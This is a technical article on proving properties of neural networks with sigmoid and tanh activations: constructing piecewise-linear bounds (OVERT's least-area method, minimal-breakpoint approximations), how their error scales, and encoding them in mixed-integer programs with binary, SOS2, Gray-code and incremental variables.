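# Fixed piecewise-linear bounds and adaptive interval splitting for verifying sigmoid and tanh networks

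## The verification problem and why smooth activations need bounds

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given region. Testing cannot do this, because even a small region holds far more inputs than anyone can run. The most efficient methods for finding such a proof describe the network with linear constraints. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), two S-shaped functions that many networks apply at every neuron, cannot be described exactly this way, so the verifier (the program that searches for the proof) encloses each curve between straight lines. Cutting the curve into more pieces brings the lines closer to it but makes the problem larger. Should the verifier decide how finely to cut each curve in advance, or as it searches?

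### What the verifier has to show

Each neuron in a feedforward network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear activation function. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines the verification task as showing that h(x) > 0 for every x in C, where C is the region of inputs and h is the network followed by a function that reduces its output to a single number. For an image classifier, C might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and h might be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If h is positive throughout C, no change within that limit alters the predicted label.

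*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a single output number can represent any combination of linear inequalities on the network's output, joined by "and" and "or", if extra layers are added at the end of the network. The verifier then needs only the sign of the smallest value of h on C, not the value itself. Any lower bound above zero proves the property, and any one input in C with h(x) ≤ 0 refutes it, which anybody can check by running the network.

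A verifier run can therefore end with the property proved, refuted or unknown. In the field's annual competition, a correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The result may be unknown because the verifier ran out of time, in which case a longer run might help, or because it finished its search on a model of the network too coarse to settle the matter, in which case more time on the same model will not help.

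### Sigmoid, tanh and the contrast with ReLU

The sigmoid and tanh are

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and tanh from −1 to 1. They are the same curve at different scales, since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. Their derivatives are

σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) and tanh′(x) = 1 − tanh²(x),

which peak at x = 0 with values of 1/4 and 1. Differentiating again gives σ″ = σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ) and tanh″ = −2 tanh (1 − tanh²). Both second derivatives are positive to the left of 0, negative to the right, and zero only at 0 itself. Each function thus has a single inflection point, at 0, where it passes from convex (bending upwards) to concave (bending downwards).

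Most work on verification has concentrated on a simpler function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz et al., 2025) describes as the most commonly used activation today. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual classification, in which a ReLU is active if its input is certain to be positive, inactive if its input is certain to be zero or less, and unstable if the verifier cannot tell. An active ReLU returns its input and an inactive one returns zero, so both are linear. Splitting an unstable ReLU's input range at 0 makes it exactly linear on each side. A network with n unstable ReLUs therefore breaks up into at most 2ⁿ linear problems. That number may be too large to be practical, but it is finite, and none of the problems requires approximating a ReLU.

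No split makes a smooth activation, meaning one with no linear pieces, exactly linear. The second derivative of tanh, for example, is zero at only one point, so tanh is not straight on any subinterval. Splitting does shrink the error, though. On the interval [0, 2], the closest pair of parallel lines that encloses tanh has a vertical gap of about 0.283. If we cut the interval at 1, the best pairs on the two halves have gaps of 0.082 and 0.043. For short intervals, the gap falls roughly with the square of the width, so halving the width divides the gap by about four, but it never reaches zero. A proof about a smooth network succeeds when the remaining error is smaller than the margin by which the property holds, so a property that holds by a smaller margin needs finer pieces.

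### Pre-activation intervals and over-approximation

How well straight lines fit an activation curve depends on which part of the curve they have to cover. The verifier therefore begins by computing a pre-activation interval for each neuron, which is a proven range [l, u] for the input to its activation function. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries ranges through the network one layer at a time. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The network's two hidden neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so both have the pre-activation interval [−2, 2].

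Those intervals are correct, but they don't capture the relationship between the two sums, which cannot both equal 2 because that would require x₁ = 2. Bound propagation preserves more of this relationship by passing linear upper and lower bounds through the layers instead of intervals. The result is a bound on the output in terms of the original inputs, of the form h(x) ≥ a·x + c. A short formula gives the bound's minimum over a box of inputs. To get the pre-activation intervals of a deeper layer, the verifier treats that layer as the output and runs the same procedure. The lines drawn at one layer determine the intervals at the next, which determine the lines drawn there, so looseness early in the network carries over to later layers.

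Replacing a curve by the band between two lines produces an over-approximation, a model that allows every behaviour of the real network and possibly more. If the model cannot violate the property, neither can the network, and the proof carries over. The reverse does not hold. Suppose a single tanh neuron has input z between 0 and 2, and the property is

h(z) = 0.8z − tanh(z) + 0.1 > 0.

This is true, and the smallest value of h is about 0.038. If we replace tanh with the closest parallel lines that bound it on [0, 2], the upper line has height 0.283 at z = 0, so h can fall to about −0.18 there in the over-approximation, although its real value is 0.1. The point z = 0 is then a spurious counterexample, meaning that it violates the property in the over-approximation but not in the real system. Running the real network on that input shows that the counterexample is spurious, but does not prove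 the property.

Zhang and colleagues show that looser lines around the sigmoid can give tighter output bounds. For their small network, lines chosen to enclose the least area around the curve gave an output range of [−0.079, 6.073], which leaves the property undecided. The tangents at the two ends of the interval lie much further apart (a vertical gap of about 0.34 against 0.055), but they gave [0.177, 5.817], which proves the property. The end tangents are flatter, so variation in the inputs moves the resulting bound less. Slope also matters in the tanh example, where the line 0.8z + 0.063 lies above tanh on all of [0, 2] and would settle the property at once because its slope happens to suit this h. Many verifiers therefore tune slopes to the property. With hundreds of neurons in several layers, though, tuning one pair of lines per neuron often leaves too much error, and the verifier has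 to split intervals.

### Integer programs and branch-and-bound

One way to put the cuts into the model is a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, which has a linear objective and linear constraints but restricts some of its variables to whole numbers. Bunel and colleagues give the standard encoding of a ReLU with input v in [l, u] and output y. A variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is active, and the constraints are

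y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ v − l(1 − δ).

The constraints force y = 0 when δ = 0 and y = v when δ = 1. For a sigmoid or tanh, integer variables can instead select which linear piece of a bound applies, and a special ordered set (SOS2) can do the same.

Solving a MILP is hard in general, so solvers rely on its LP relaxation, a much easier linear program in which δ may take any value between 0 and 1. Every feasible solution of the MILP is also feasible for the relaxation, so the relaxation's minimum is never above the true minimum, but it can be well below it. For example, when l = −1, u = 1 and v = 0, the ReLU returns 0, but the relaxation with δ = ½ permits any output up to ½.

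Branch-and-bound closes such gaps by dividing a problem into subproblems and computing a bound for each. In verification, it discards every subproblem whose lower bound on h is above zero and divides the rest again. The method works because, as *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes, over-approximations are tighter on subproblems than on the original problem. In the tanh example, splitting the interval at z = 1 and drawing new bounding lines on each half raises the lower bound on h from −0.18 to 0.018 on [0, 1] and 0.095 on [1, 2]. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete.

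Changing the constant from 0.1 to 0.07 makes the property harder to verify, because the true minimum is then only about 0.008. Repeated halving, still with the closest parallel lines, needs four cuts. The first is at 1, and the other three divide [0, 1] into quarters, leaving [1, 2] whole. This gives five pieces, while an evenly spaced partition as fine as the smallest of them would use eight. If the constant were 0.3 instead, the original pair of lines would be enough and any cuts would be unnecessary. This example has only one neuron, but the difficulty of choosing a partition before knowing the margin is the same in a real network.

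*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially, which verifiers limit by recomputing bounds after each split and using heuristics to choose which neuron to split next. If every branch needs twenty splits, there are about a million subproblems at the bottom of the tree.

### Networks in a closed loop

The same bounds are harder to apply in a closed-loop system, where a network controls a plant, such as a vehicle or a motor. The network reads the plant's state, and its output drives the next state. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki et al., 2021) uses an inverted pendulum as an example. Its state is the angle and angular velocity, from which the network sets a torque at the pivot. One property to verify is that the angle stays above −0.2167 radians for 25 time steps, from any starting angle between 1 and 1.2 radians and any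 starting angular velocity between 0 and 0.2.

To prove this, the verifier encloses the reachable set (all the states the system can be in) at each step and checks that the enclosure avoids the unsafe states. The plant is also nonlinear (the pendulum's motion depends on the sine of the angle), and looseness in the enclosure at one step enlarges the set from which the next step starts. If an enclosure touches the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop* that it does not imply that the system is unsafe.

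Running a controller repeatedly also multiplies the number of activation curves to bound. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring. Two of its controllers have three hidden layers of 20 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output, and they act every half second for five seconds. Each has 61 smooth activations per control step, or 610 over the five seconds. With four segments per activation, the upper bounds alone would need 2,440 segments, excluding anything for the plant.

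### Two approaches and three measures

The fixed approach replaces each smooth activation with piecewise-linear bounds, which are functions made of straight segments. The upper bound lies on or above the curve, and the lower bound lies on or below it. The endpoints of the segments are called breakpoints. The verifier fixes this partition before the solver starts and gives it the whole problem as a MILP. OVERT, a tool for closed-loop systems, builds its bounds this way. The MILP solver still runs branch-and-bound internally, but it can only select among the existing segments, so any error they introduce remains even when the solver finds the model's exact minimum.

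Adaptive splitting begins with one pair of lines per activation. When the resulting bound on h is too weak, the verifier splits one pre-activation interval in two, draws new lines on each part, and continues with both subproblems. GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, does this for sigmoid, tanh and many other functions. Its error has no preset minimum, but there is no useful upper bound on how many subproblems it may need. A single verifier can use both approaches. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, uses GenBaB for general nonlinearities and, as Ladner and colleagues report, a mixed-integer formulation for some smaller networks.

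Comparing them takes three measures, none of which is entirely straightforward:

- **Size.** For a MILP this is the number of variables and constraints, particularly the whole-number variables. For adaptive splitting it is the number of subproblems, each of which may be cheap to bound. The two counts are not in the same unit.
- **Error.** The gap between curve and bound at one neuron is easy to state, but the proof depends on the slack that reaches h, and Zhang and colleagues' example shows that a smaller gap at the neuron can go with a worse bound at the output.
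- **Runtime.** Averages mislead here, because a stronger verifier also finishes the hard cases and these raise its average. Shi and colleagues instead plot how many properties each method proves within a given time.

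## Constructing piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds for sigmoid and tanh

The piecewise-linear bounds in the fixed approach must be sound, never crossing to the wrong side of the curve. They should also be tight, staying close to the curve with few segments. For sigmoid and tanh, the shape of the curve makes the bounds sound for almost any choice of breakpoints. Tightness is harder to achieve, and researchers have used two criteria for it. OVERT minimises the area between the bound and the curve, while separate work in operations research minimises the largest vertical gap.

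### Secants on one part, tangents on the other

A secant is a straight line through two points of a curve. A tangent touches the curve at one point and has the same slope there. Where a function is convex, it sags below the secant between any two of its points and never falls below any of its tangents, so secants make upper bounds and tangents make lower bounds. Where it is concave, the roles swap. The sigmoid and tanh switch from convex to concave at 0, so on a pre-activation interval [l, u] that contains 0, building the upper bound takes three steps:

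1. Cut the interval at the inflection point, 0.
2. On [l, 0], pick points on the curve, including both ends, and join neighbouring points with secants.
3. On [0, u], pick several tangents and pass from each one to the next where they cross.

The lower bound uses tangents on [l, 0] and secants on [0, u]. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), rotating an upper bound by 180° about the origin gives a lower bound, so on a symmetric interval only one of the two needs to be computed. The sigmoid is a rescaled tanh, so any upper bound g for tanh gives the upper bound ½ + ½ g(x/2) for the sigmoid, with half the gap. This is useful in OVERT, whose built-in functions include tanh but not the sigmoid.

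The two parts of the bound do not automatically meet at 0. The secants end on the curve there, but a tangent that touches the curve elsewhere passes above it, so the upper bound would jump. The bound would still be sound, but OVERT writes each bound as a single formula of max and min operations, which can only describe a continuous function. Sidrane and colleagues therefore require the first and last tangents on each part to touch the curve at the ends of that part, so that both parts of the bound meet the curve at 0.

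### Placing breakpoints by least area

Suppose f is convex on [a, b], with breakpoints a = x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ = b. The area under the secants is a sum of trapezoids,

Σ ½ (f(xᵢ₋₁) + f(xᵢ)) (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁).

The area under f itself does not depend on the breakpoints, so the smallest sum also gives the smallest area between the bound and the curve. Differentiating with respect to one inner breakpoint xᵢ and setting the result to zero gives OVERT's condition:

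f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁).

In words, the slope of the curve at each breakpoint equals the slope of the secant joining its two neighbours. If we hold the neighbours fixed and insert a breakpoint between them, the two new secants cut a triangle off the area under the old one. The triangle is largest when the breakpoint is as far below the old secant as possible, which happens where the tangent to the curve is parallel to that secant.

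That argument gives the best position for one breakpoint when its neighbours are fixed. OVERT has to place all the breakpoints together, so it solves the full set of equations with a numerical solver. Sidrane and colleagues did not prove that a solution is always a minimum, although it appeared to be one in practice. Liu (2024), in *Optimal breakpoint selection method for piecewise linear approximation*, handles convex and concave functions by adjusting one breakpoint at a time, based on the positions of its neighbours.

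Constructing tangent bounds requires choosing where each segment begins and ends and where it touches the curve. On a fixed segment of a concave function f, the best tangent, meaning the one with the least area under it, touches at the midpoint m. The area under a straight line over an interval is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint. Every tangent to a concave function lies on or above the function, so its height at m is at least f(m), and the tangent at m attains this minimum.

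With midpoint tangents, the total area under the bound is Σ f(mᵢ)(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁), where mᵢ is the midpoint of the i-th segment. Setting the derivative with respect to each breakpoint to zero shows that neighbouring tangents must have the same height at the breakpoint between them. Minimising the area therefore makes the bound continuous within each part, and the extra requirement on the end tangents is needed only at the join at 0.

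A numerical solver may return breakpoints that are slightly wrong, or badly wrong if it fails to converge. With secants, these errors affect only tightness, because a secant between two points of a convex curve is an upper bound between those points. On tanh over [−π/2, 0] with two secants, the best breakpoint is at −0.767 and the largest gap is 0.044. Moving the breakpoint to −0.5 doubles the largest gap to 0.087, but the bound still lies above the curve. Misplaced tangents are also sound, though neighbouring ones may no longer meet at the breakpoint. When tangents form an upper bound, OVERT uses the higher of the two values at the breakpoint, which can only raise the bound.

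### OVERT's bound for tanh

Sidrane and colleagues illustrate the construction with tanh on [−π/2, π/2], using two segments on each side of 0. The upper bound joins these five points:

| x | −1.571 | −0.767 | 0 | 0.794 | 1.571 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | −0.917 | −0.645 | 0 | 0.794 | 0.917 |
| tanh(x) | −0.917 | −0.645 | 0 | 0.661 | 0.917 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.133 | 0 |

The left side has one breakpoint to choose. The secant that skips it has slope 0.917/1.571 = 0.584. Setting the derivative of tanh equal to this slope, 1 − tanh²(x) = 0.584, gives tanh(x) = −0.645 and x = −0.767. The largest gaps between tanh and the two secants that meet at this breakpoint are 0.043 and 0.044.

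On the right, the two tangents must touch the curve at the ends of the part. They are y = x at 0 and y = 0.668 + 0.159x at π/2, and they cross at x = 0.794, where tanh is 0.661. The gap there is 0.133, the largest on the bound and three times the largest gap on the left.

The end tangents cause most of this difference. With two segments, the ends of the part determine both tangents, so there is nothing to optimise. Two midpoint tangents on the same interval would cross at about x = 0.757 and keep the gap to at most 0.051, but they would miss the curve at 0, and the bound would jump there. Requiring continuity makes the largest gap about 2.6 times as big in this example. Using more segments reduces this increase, because only the outermost tangents touch the curve at an end and the optimiser can shorten their segments. In their experiments, Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments to keep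 the largest relative error of each bound below 2%.

The same example shows why OVERT adds a margin for rounding. The table gives tanh(π/2) as 0.917, but to five places it is 0.91715, so a bound that used the table's value would be 0.00015 too low at the right-hand end and therefore unsound. Computer arithmetic rounds much later than the third decimal place, but it can still put a line that should touch the curve slightly on the wrong side. OVERT therefore raises every point of the upper bound by a small constant and lowers every point of the lower bound by the same amount. In the bounds that Sidrane and colleagues print for the sine in their pendulum model, this constant is 0.01.

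### The fewest breakpoints for a given error

The alternative is to fix a tolerance ε and look for a continuous piecewise-linear function p that stays within ε of f everywhere and has as few breakpoints as possible. At this stage p approximates f but does not yet bound it, so p may cross the curve, and its breakpoints need not lie on it.

Warwicker and Rebennack (2024), in *Efficient continuous piecewise linear regression for linearising univariate non-linear functions*, solve this problem by alternating between two tasks. The first is to fit sample points from the curve using Imai and Iri's 1986 algorithm. Shifting the samples up and down by a tolerance ξ gives the walls of a tunnel, and the approximation must be a path through it. The algorithm finds the region of the tunnel that a single straight line can reach from the left end without crossing a wall. The far edge of this region is called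 a "window", and the algorithm repeats the search from each window until it can reach the right end. A path with k segments cannot get past the kth window, so this method gives the smallest possible number of segments, with breakpoints on the windows. Its running time is linear in the number of samples.

A path that fits the samples may still be too far from the curve between them, so the second task is to check the fit. The method sets ξ to 0.8ε to leave some slack, then uses a global optimiser to find the largest error against f. If that error exceeds ξ by more than 0.1ε, the method adds the points with the worst errors to the samples and fits again. Warwicker and Rebennack prove that this process ends after finitely many rounds. For tanh on [−5, 5] with ε = 0.005, the method found a solution with 14 breakpoints in five rounds and 1.38 seconds. The fastest of the three earlier methods they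 ran took 287 seconds.

They argue that the breakpoint count is minimal because any approximation that fits the whole curve also fits the samples, so it needs at least as many breakpoints as the samples do. But the algorithm fits the samples to within ξ = 0.8ε, not ε, so the argument rules out approximations with fewer breakpoints and errors up to 0.8ε, but not those with errors between 0.8ε and ε.

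*Optimal Piecewise Linear Approximations for Sigmoid, Tanh, Probability Density and Cumulative Distribution* (Warwicker and Rebennack, 2026) uses the method to tabulate breakpoints for the sigmoid on [−7, 7] and tanh on [−4, 4], so others don't have to run it. Some of the reported maximum errors are below, next to the errors from evenly spaced breakpoints on the curve.

| Breakpoints | Segments | Sigmoid, optimal | Sigmoid, uniform | Tanh, optimal | Tanh, uniform |
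|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.0274 | 0.0568 | 0.0584 | 0.148 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.0108 | 0.0502 | 0.0228 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.00357 | 0.0273 | 0.00750 | 0.0673 |
| 14 | 13 | 0.00177 | 0.0131 | 0.00370 | 0.0351 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.000850 | 0.00640 | 0.00178 | 0.0159 |

The open point in the minimality argument does not seem to affect these values. For the sigmoid with four breakpoints, solving directly for the best symmetric fit by making all its peak errors equal also gives about 0.027. Rebennack and Kallrath (2014) provide an independent check for tanh in *Continuous Piecewise Linear Delta-Approximations for Univariate Functions*. They used a different optimisation method on the slightly wider interval [−5, 5] and found that the best possible error with four breakpoints is between 0.0629 and 0.0637. This is a little above the 0.0584 in the table, as one would expect from the extra width.

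With 20 breakpoints, the optimal error for the sigmoid is 7.5 times smaller than the error with uniform breakpoints. A factor of about two comes from allowing breakpoints off the curve, since a line that crosses the curve can split its error between the two sides. The rest comes from spacing the breakpoints unevenly. Even spacing is optimal for a function such as x², which has the same second derivative everywhere, but the sigmoid is nearly straight over much of [−7, 7] and bends mostly between 0 and about 3 on either side. Going from four to six breakpoints barely reduces the error with even spacing, but it cuts the optimal error by more than half.

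The six-breakpoint solution for the sigmoid joins the points (−7, −0.010), (−2.887, 0.042), (−1.368, 0.192), (1.370, 0.808), (2.891, 0.958) and (7, 1.010), with coordinates rounded. Its first and last values lie outside the sigmoid's range of 0 to 1, and its middle segment passes through the inflection point at 0 without a breakpoint there. The secant-and-tangent construction splits the sigmoid at 0 for convenience, but a method based on the largest error doesn't need this split.

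### Turning an approximation into sound bounds

An approximation that crosses the curve cannot serve as a bound in a proof, but shifting it vertically can turn it into one. If p stays within ε of f, then p + ε is never below f and p − ε is never above it. The upper bound is 2ε above the curve wherever p was already ε too high, and closer everywhere else. In the six-breakpoint example, where ε is 0.0108, the upper bound touches the sigmoid at x = −2.887, but at x = 1.370 it is 0.819 while the sigmoid is 0.797.

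No other construction with the same number of breakpoints can avoid this doubling. Rebennack and Kallrath prove this by reversing the shift. Suppose an upper bound with that many breakpoints stayed within δ of the curve, with δ smaller than 2ε. Lowering it by δ/2 would give an approximation with error at most δ/2, which is less than ε, contradicting the assumption that p is the best approximation. The same reasoning shows that shifting preserves the minimal number of breakpoints.

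Bounds used for verification can therefore be off by up to twice the optimal error in the table. Ten breakpoints for the sigmoid give an upper bound within 0.00714 of the curve, and reducing that one-sided gap to about 0.0036 takes 14 breakpoints. A smaller model partly offsets this, because the upper and lower bounds are the same function at different heights and share one set of breakpoints, whereas OVERT's bounds bend at different places.

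The shifted bounds also show how the two criteria differ. OVERT's four-segment upper bound for tanh has a largest gap of 0.133 and an average gap of 0.033 over [−π/2, π/2]. Warwicker and Rebennack's three-segment approximation, shifted upwards, has a largest gap of 0.117 over the much wider interval [−4, 4], but its average gap is about 0.058. OVERT's least-area bound stays close to the curve over most of its range but has a large gap in one place, while the other bound spreads its error more evenly. A verifier's proof must hold at every input, including those where the gap is largest, so the largest gap is the safer criterion when nobody knows in advance which part of the curve will matter. Rebennack and Kallrath suggest using both criteria in order, first finding the fewest breakpoints, then minimizing the largest error with that many breakpoints, and only then minimizing the area.

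### How the error falls as segments are added

The gap between a curve and a secant depends on the secant's width and on how sharply the curve bends. Let the secant run from a to b = a + w, and let e(t) be its height above f at t. Fix a point x between a and b, and choose the constant K so that

e(t) − K(t − a)(b − t)

is zero at t = x. The expression is also zero at a and b, which makes three zeros. Between each pair of neighbouring zeros its derivative must vanish, so its second derivative must vanish somewhere too, at a point we can call c. As the second derivative is −f″(t) + 2K, it follows that K = f″(c)/2, and so

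e(x) = ½ f″(c)(x − a)(b − x).

The product (x − a)(b − x) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals w²/4, so the gap is at most w² · max|f″| / 8.

The same limit applies to a tangent at the segment's midpoint. At a distance d from the point where it touches the curve, a tangent's gap is at most d² · max|f″| / 2, and for a midpoint tangent d is at most w/2. For a tangent that touches at the end of its segment, d can be as large as w, which makes the limit four times as high. An endpoint tangent produced the gap of 0.133 in OVERT's example.

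Dividing an interval of length L into n equal segments gives each a width of w = L/n, so the error is at most L² · max|f″| / (8n²). About L · √(max|f″| / (8ε)) segments are therefore enough to keep the error within ε, and reducing the error tenfold takes about 3.2 times as many segments. In *On the number of segments needed in a piecewise linear approximation*, written for designers of arithmetic circuits, Sasao, Frenzen and Butler (2010) studied how this number depends on the interval and the error.

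The largest value of |f″| is 0.096 for the sigmoid and 0.770 for tanh. With 19 equal segments, the formula bounds the sigmoid's error on [−7, 7] by 0.0065, and the uniform error in the table is 0.0064. For tanh on [−4, 4], the bound is 0.0171 and the error in the table is 0.0159. With three segments, the formula greatly overestimates the error (0.26 against 0.0568 for the sigmoid), because it uses the maximum |f″| across segments that are mostly flat.

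For optimal breakpoints, the law predicts that n² times the error stays roughly constant. For the sigmoid, this product is 0.25 with three segments, 0.29 with nine and 0.31 with 19. For tanh, it is 0.53, 0.61 and 0.64. The errors fall more than thirtyfold over the same range, so the law holds well, with a slight drift at small n.

We can also work out where the drift ends. A line that may cross the curve has about half the error of a secant, or w²|f″|/16 on a short segment. If every segment has the same error ε, its width must be 4√(ε/|f″|), and adding up the segments gives

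n²ε ≈ (∫ √|f″(x)| dx)² / 16.

This comes to 0.32 for the sigmoid on [−7, 7] and 0.67 for tanh on [−4, 4], just above the last products in the table. Tanh needs about √2 times as many segments as the sigmoid for the same error because it is the same curve at twice the height.

The calculation also shows that a least-error partition puts a larger share of its segments where the curve bends most than a least-area partition does. Equalising the error across segments requires a segment density proportional to |f″|^(1/2). The area between the curve and a short secant of width w is about w³|f″|/12, and minimising the total area gives a density proportional to |f″|^(1/3).

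### Flat tails and other intervals

Both functions level off, so a partition does not have to extend very far. Warwicker and Rebennack chose [−7, 7] for the sigmoid and [−4, 4] for tanh because outside these intervals each function is within 0.001 of an asymptote. Constant bounds are enough there. The sigmoid lies between 0 and σ(−7) ≈ 0.0009 to the left of −7, and between σ(7) and 1 to the right of 7. Tanh lies between −1 and tanh(−4) to the left of −4, and between tanh(4) and 1 to the right of 4.

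A continuous bound over a wider range needs one more breakpoint at each end, unless the outermost breakpoint can move outwards with the longer segment still meeting the tolerance. For the sigmoid on [−10, 10] with a tolerance of 0.02, Warwicker and Rebennack keep the six breakpoints above and add points on the curve at −10 and 10.

Pre-activation intervals are often narrower than the tabulated range, so the verifier can cut the tabulated function off at l and u and interpolate its values there. On [−3, 7], for example, the sigmoid's first breakpoint moves from −7 to −3, where the interpolated value is 0.0406. This cannot increase the error, but a better approximation may exist for the narrower interval. On [−1, 1], only part of the six-breakpoint solution's middle segment remains, with an error of 0.0108. A line fitted to [−1, 1] would have an error of about 0.0046.

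Fitting the bounds to each neuron's own interval avoids this waste and is practical for networks of moderate size. On [−5, 5], Warwicker and Rebennack's method took 0.084 seconds for tanh at a tolerance of 0.01. At that rate, separate fits for the 610 activations in the cart benchmark would take just under a minute. At a tolerance of 0.005, they would take about 14 minutes.

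## Encoding the bounds with binary or SOS2 variables

The verifier has to translate the piecewise-linear bounds into linear constraints and integer variables before a MILP solver can use them. Operations researchers developed the standard translations for general optimisation problems, and Vielma, Ahmed and Nemhauser (2009) put them into a common framework in *Mixed-Integer Models for Nonseparable Piecewise-Linear Optimization*. Most of the translations below describe exactly the same model of a neuron, but they differ in how many variables they need and how much the solver can infer before it starts to branch.

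For a neuron with pre-activation z in [l, u] and output y, the breakpoints l = z₀ < z₁ < … < zₙ = u divide [l, u] into n segments. Each breakpoint zᵢ has a lower value Lᵢ and an upper value Uᵢ.

### Weights on the breakpoints

Any point on a segment is a weighted average of the segment's two ends. The convex combination encoding gives each breakpoint a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and requires

Σ λᵢ = 1, z = Σ λᵢzᵢ, Σ λᵢLᵢ ≤ y ≤ Σ λᵢUᵢ.

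The weights must also form an SOS2, so at most two are non-zero, and if two are, they are adjacent. This puts z on a single segment, so the last two sums are the values of the lower and upper bounds at z.

These constraints let y take any value between the lower and upper bounds. For example, OVERT's four-segment bounds for tanh on [−π/2, π/2] allow any y from 0.336 to 0.400 at z = 0.4, although tanh(0.4) is 0.380.

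OVERT's upper bound for tanh bends at −0.767, 0 and 0.794, and its lower bound bends at −0.794, 0 and 0.767. One set of weights can still encode both bounds. In *Building Formulations for Piecewise Linear Relaxations of Nonlinear Functions*, Lyu, Hicks and Huchette (2023) merge the two lists of breakpoints and compute each bound's value at the points it lacked. For tanh, this gives seven breakpoints, including the interval's endpoints, and six segments. In their tests on positioning a robot arm, merging made the solver up to six times faster than encoding the two bounds separately.

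Ordinary binary variables can replace the SOS2 condition. The simplest version has one binary bᵢ per segment, with

Σ bᵢ = 1, λ₀ ≤ b₁, λᵢ ≤ bᵢ + bᵢ₊₁ for 0 < i < n, λₙ ≤ bₙ.

If b₃ = 1, for example, only λ₂ and λ₃ can be positive, so z lies on the third segment. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) uses this encoding in the basic version of OvertPoly, a successor to OVERT. OvertPoly also bounds functions of several variables, so its pieces can be triangles or higher-dimensional simplices, each with its own binary variable.

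### Fewer binaries with a Gray code

Telling n segments apart takes only ⌈log₂ n⌉ bits. The disaggregated logarithmic encoding labels each segment with a string of bits and gives it two weights of its own, pᵢ for its left end and qᵢ for its right end. Writing cᵢₖ for bit k of segment i's label, the constraints are

Σ (pᵢ + qᵢ) = 1, z = Σ (pᵢzᵢ₋₁ + qᵢzᵢ),

Σ (pᵢLᵢ₋₁ + qᵢLᵢ) ≤ y ≤ Σ (pᵢUᵢ₋₁ + qᵢUᵢ),

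and, for every bit k,

Σ cᵢₖ(pᵢ + qᵢ) ≤ bₖ, Σ (1 − cᵢₖ)(pᵢ + qᵢ) ≤ 1 − bₖ.

Setting bₖ to 0 or 1 removes all weight from segments whose labels have the opposite value in position k. Once every bit is set, only the segment with the matching label keeps any weight. Any distinct labels work, but Akinwande and colleagues use a Gray code, in which the labels of neighbouring segments differ in exactly one bit.

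The Gray code becomes essential if neighbouring segments share the weight of their common breakpoint, which cuts the number of weights from 2n to n + 1. With four segments labelled 00, 01, 11 and 10, the constraints on the shared weights are

λ₃ + λ₄ ≤ b₁, λ₀ + λ₁ ≤ 1 − b₁, λ₂ ≤ b₂, λ₀ + λ₄ ≤ 1 − b₂.

A breakpoint appears in the constraints for a bit only if the segments on both sides of it have the same value for that bit. Setting b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1 allows only λ₁ and λ₂, the two ends of the second segment, to be nonzero. If we labelled the segments in ordinary counting order (00, 01, 10, 11), the two middle labels would differ in both bits and no constraint would limit λ₂. The solver could then mix z₀ with z₂ and skip z₁. The model would still contain the band, so proofs would stay valid, but it would be looser.

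Lyu and colleagues apply the same idea to polygons. They cut the band into a chain of polygons and put weights on the corners, so that (z, y) is a weighted average of one polygon's corners. In their example, a band made of eight triangles needs three binary variables when encoded as polygons, four with merged breakpoints, and eight when the two bounds are encoded separately.

### Filling the segments in order

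The incremental encoding has a variable dᵢ for each segment, which records what fraction of the segment lies to the left of z. The constraints are

z = z₀ + Σ dᵢ(zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁),

L₀ + Σ dᵢ(Lᵢ − Lᵢ₋₁) ≤ y ≤ U₀ + Σ dᵢ(Uᵢ − Uᵢ₋₁),

1 ≥ d₁ ≥ b₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ b₂ ≥ … ≥ bₙ₋₁ ≥ dₙ ≥ 0.

The chain of inequalities forces segment i and every segment before it to be full when bᵢ = 1, and every segment after it to be empty when bᵢ = 0. A segment therefore cannot start to fill until the one before it is full. The encoding uses n − 1 binary variables.

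### OVERT's hat functions

OVERT does not put weights on breakpoints. Sidrane and colleagues write the upper bound as a single formula, Σ Uᵢβᵢ(z), and the lower bound likewise. Each βᵢ is a hat-shaped function that equals 1 at zᵢ, falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring breakpoints and stays at 0 beyond them. For an inner breakpoint,

βᵢ(z) = max(0, min((z − zᵢ₋₁)/(zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁), (zᵢ₊₁ − z)/(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ))).

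The two end hats have only one sloping side, so they need a max but no min. Sidrane and colleagues chose this form to suit verification tools for ReLU networks, since a ReLU is a max. Their MILP encodes each max and min with binary variables, much as it would encode a ReLU.

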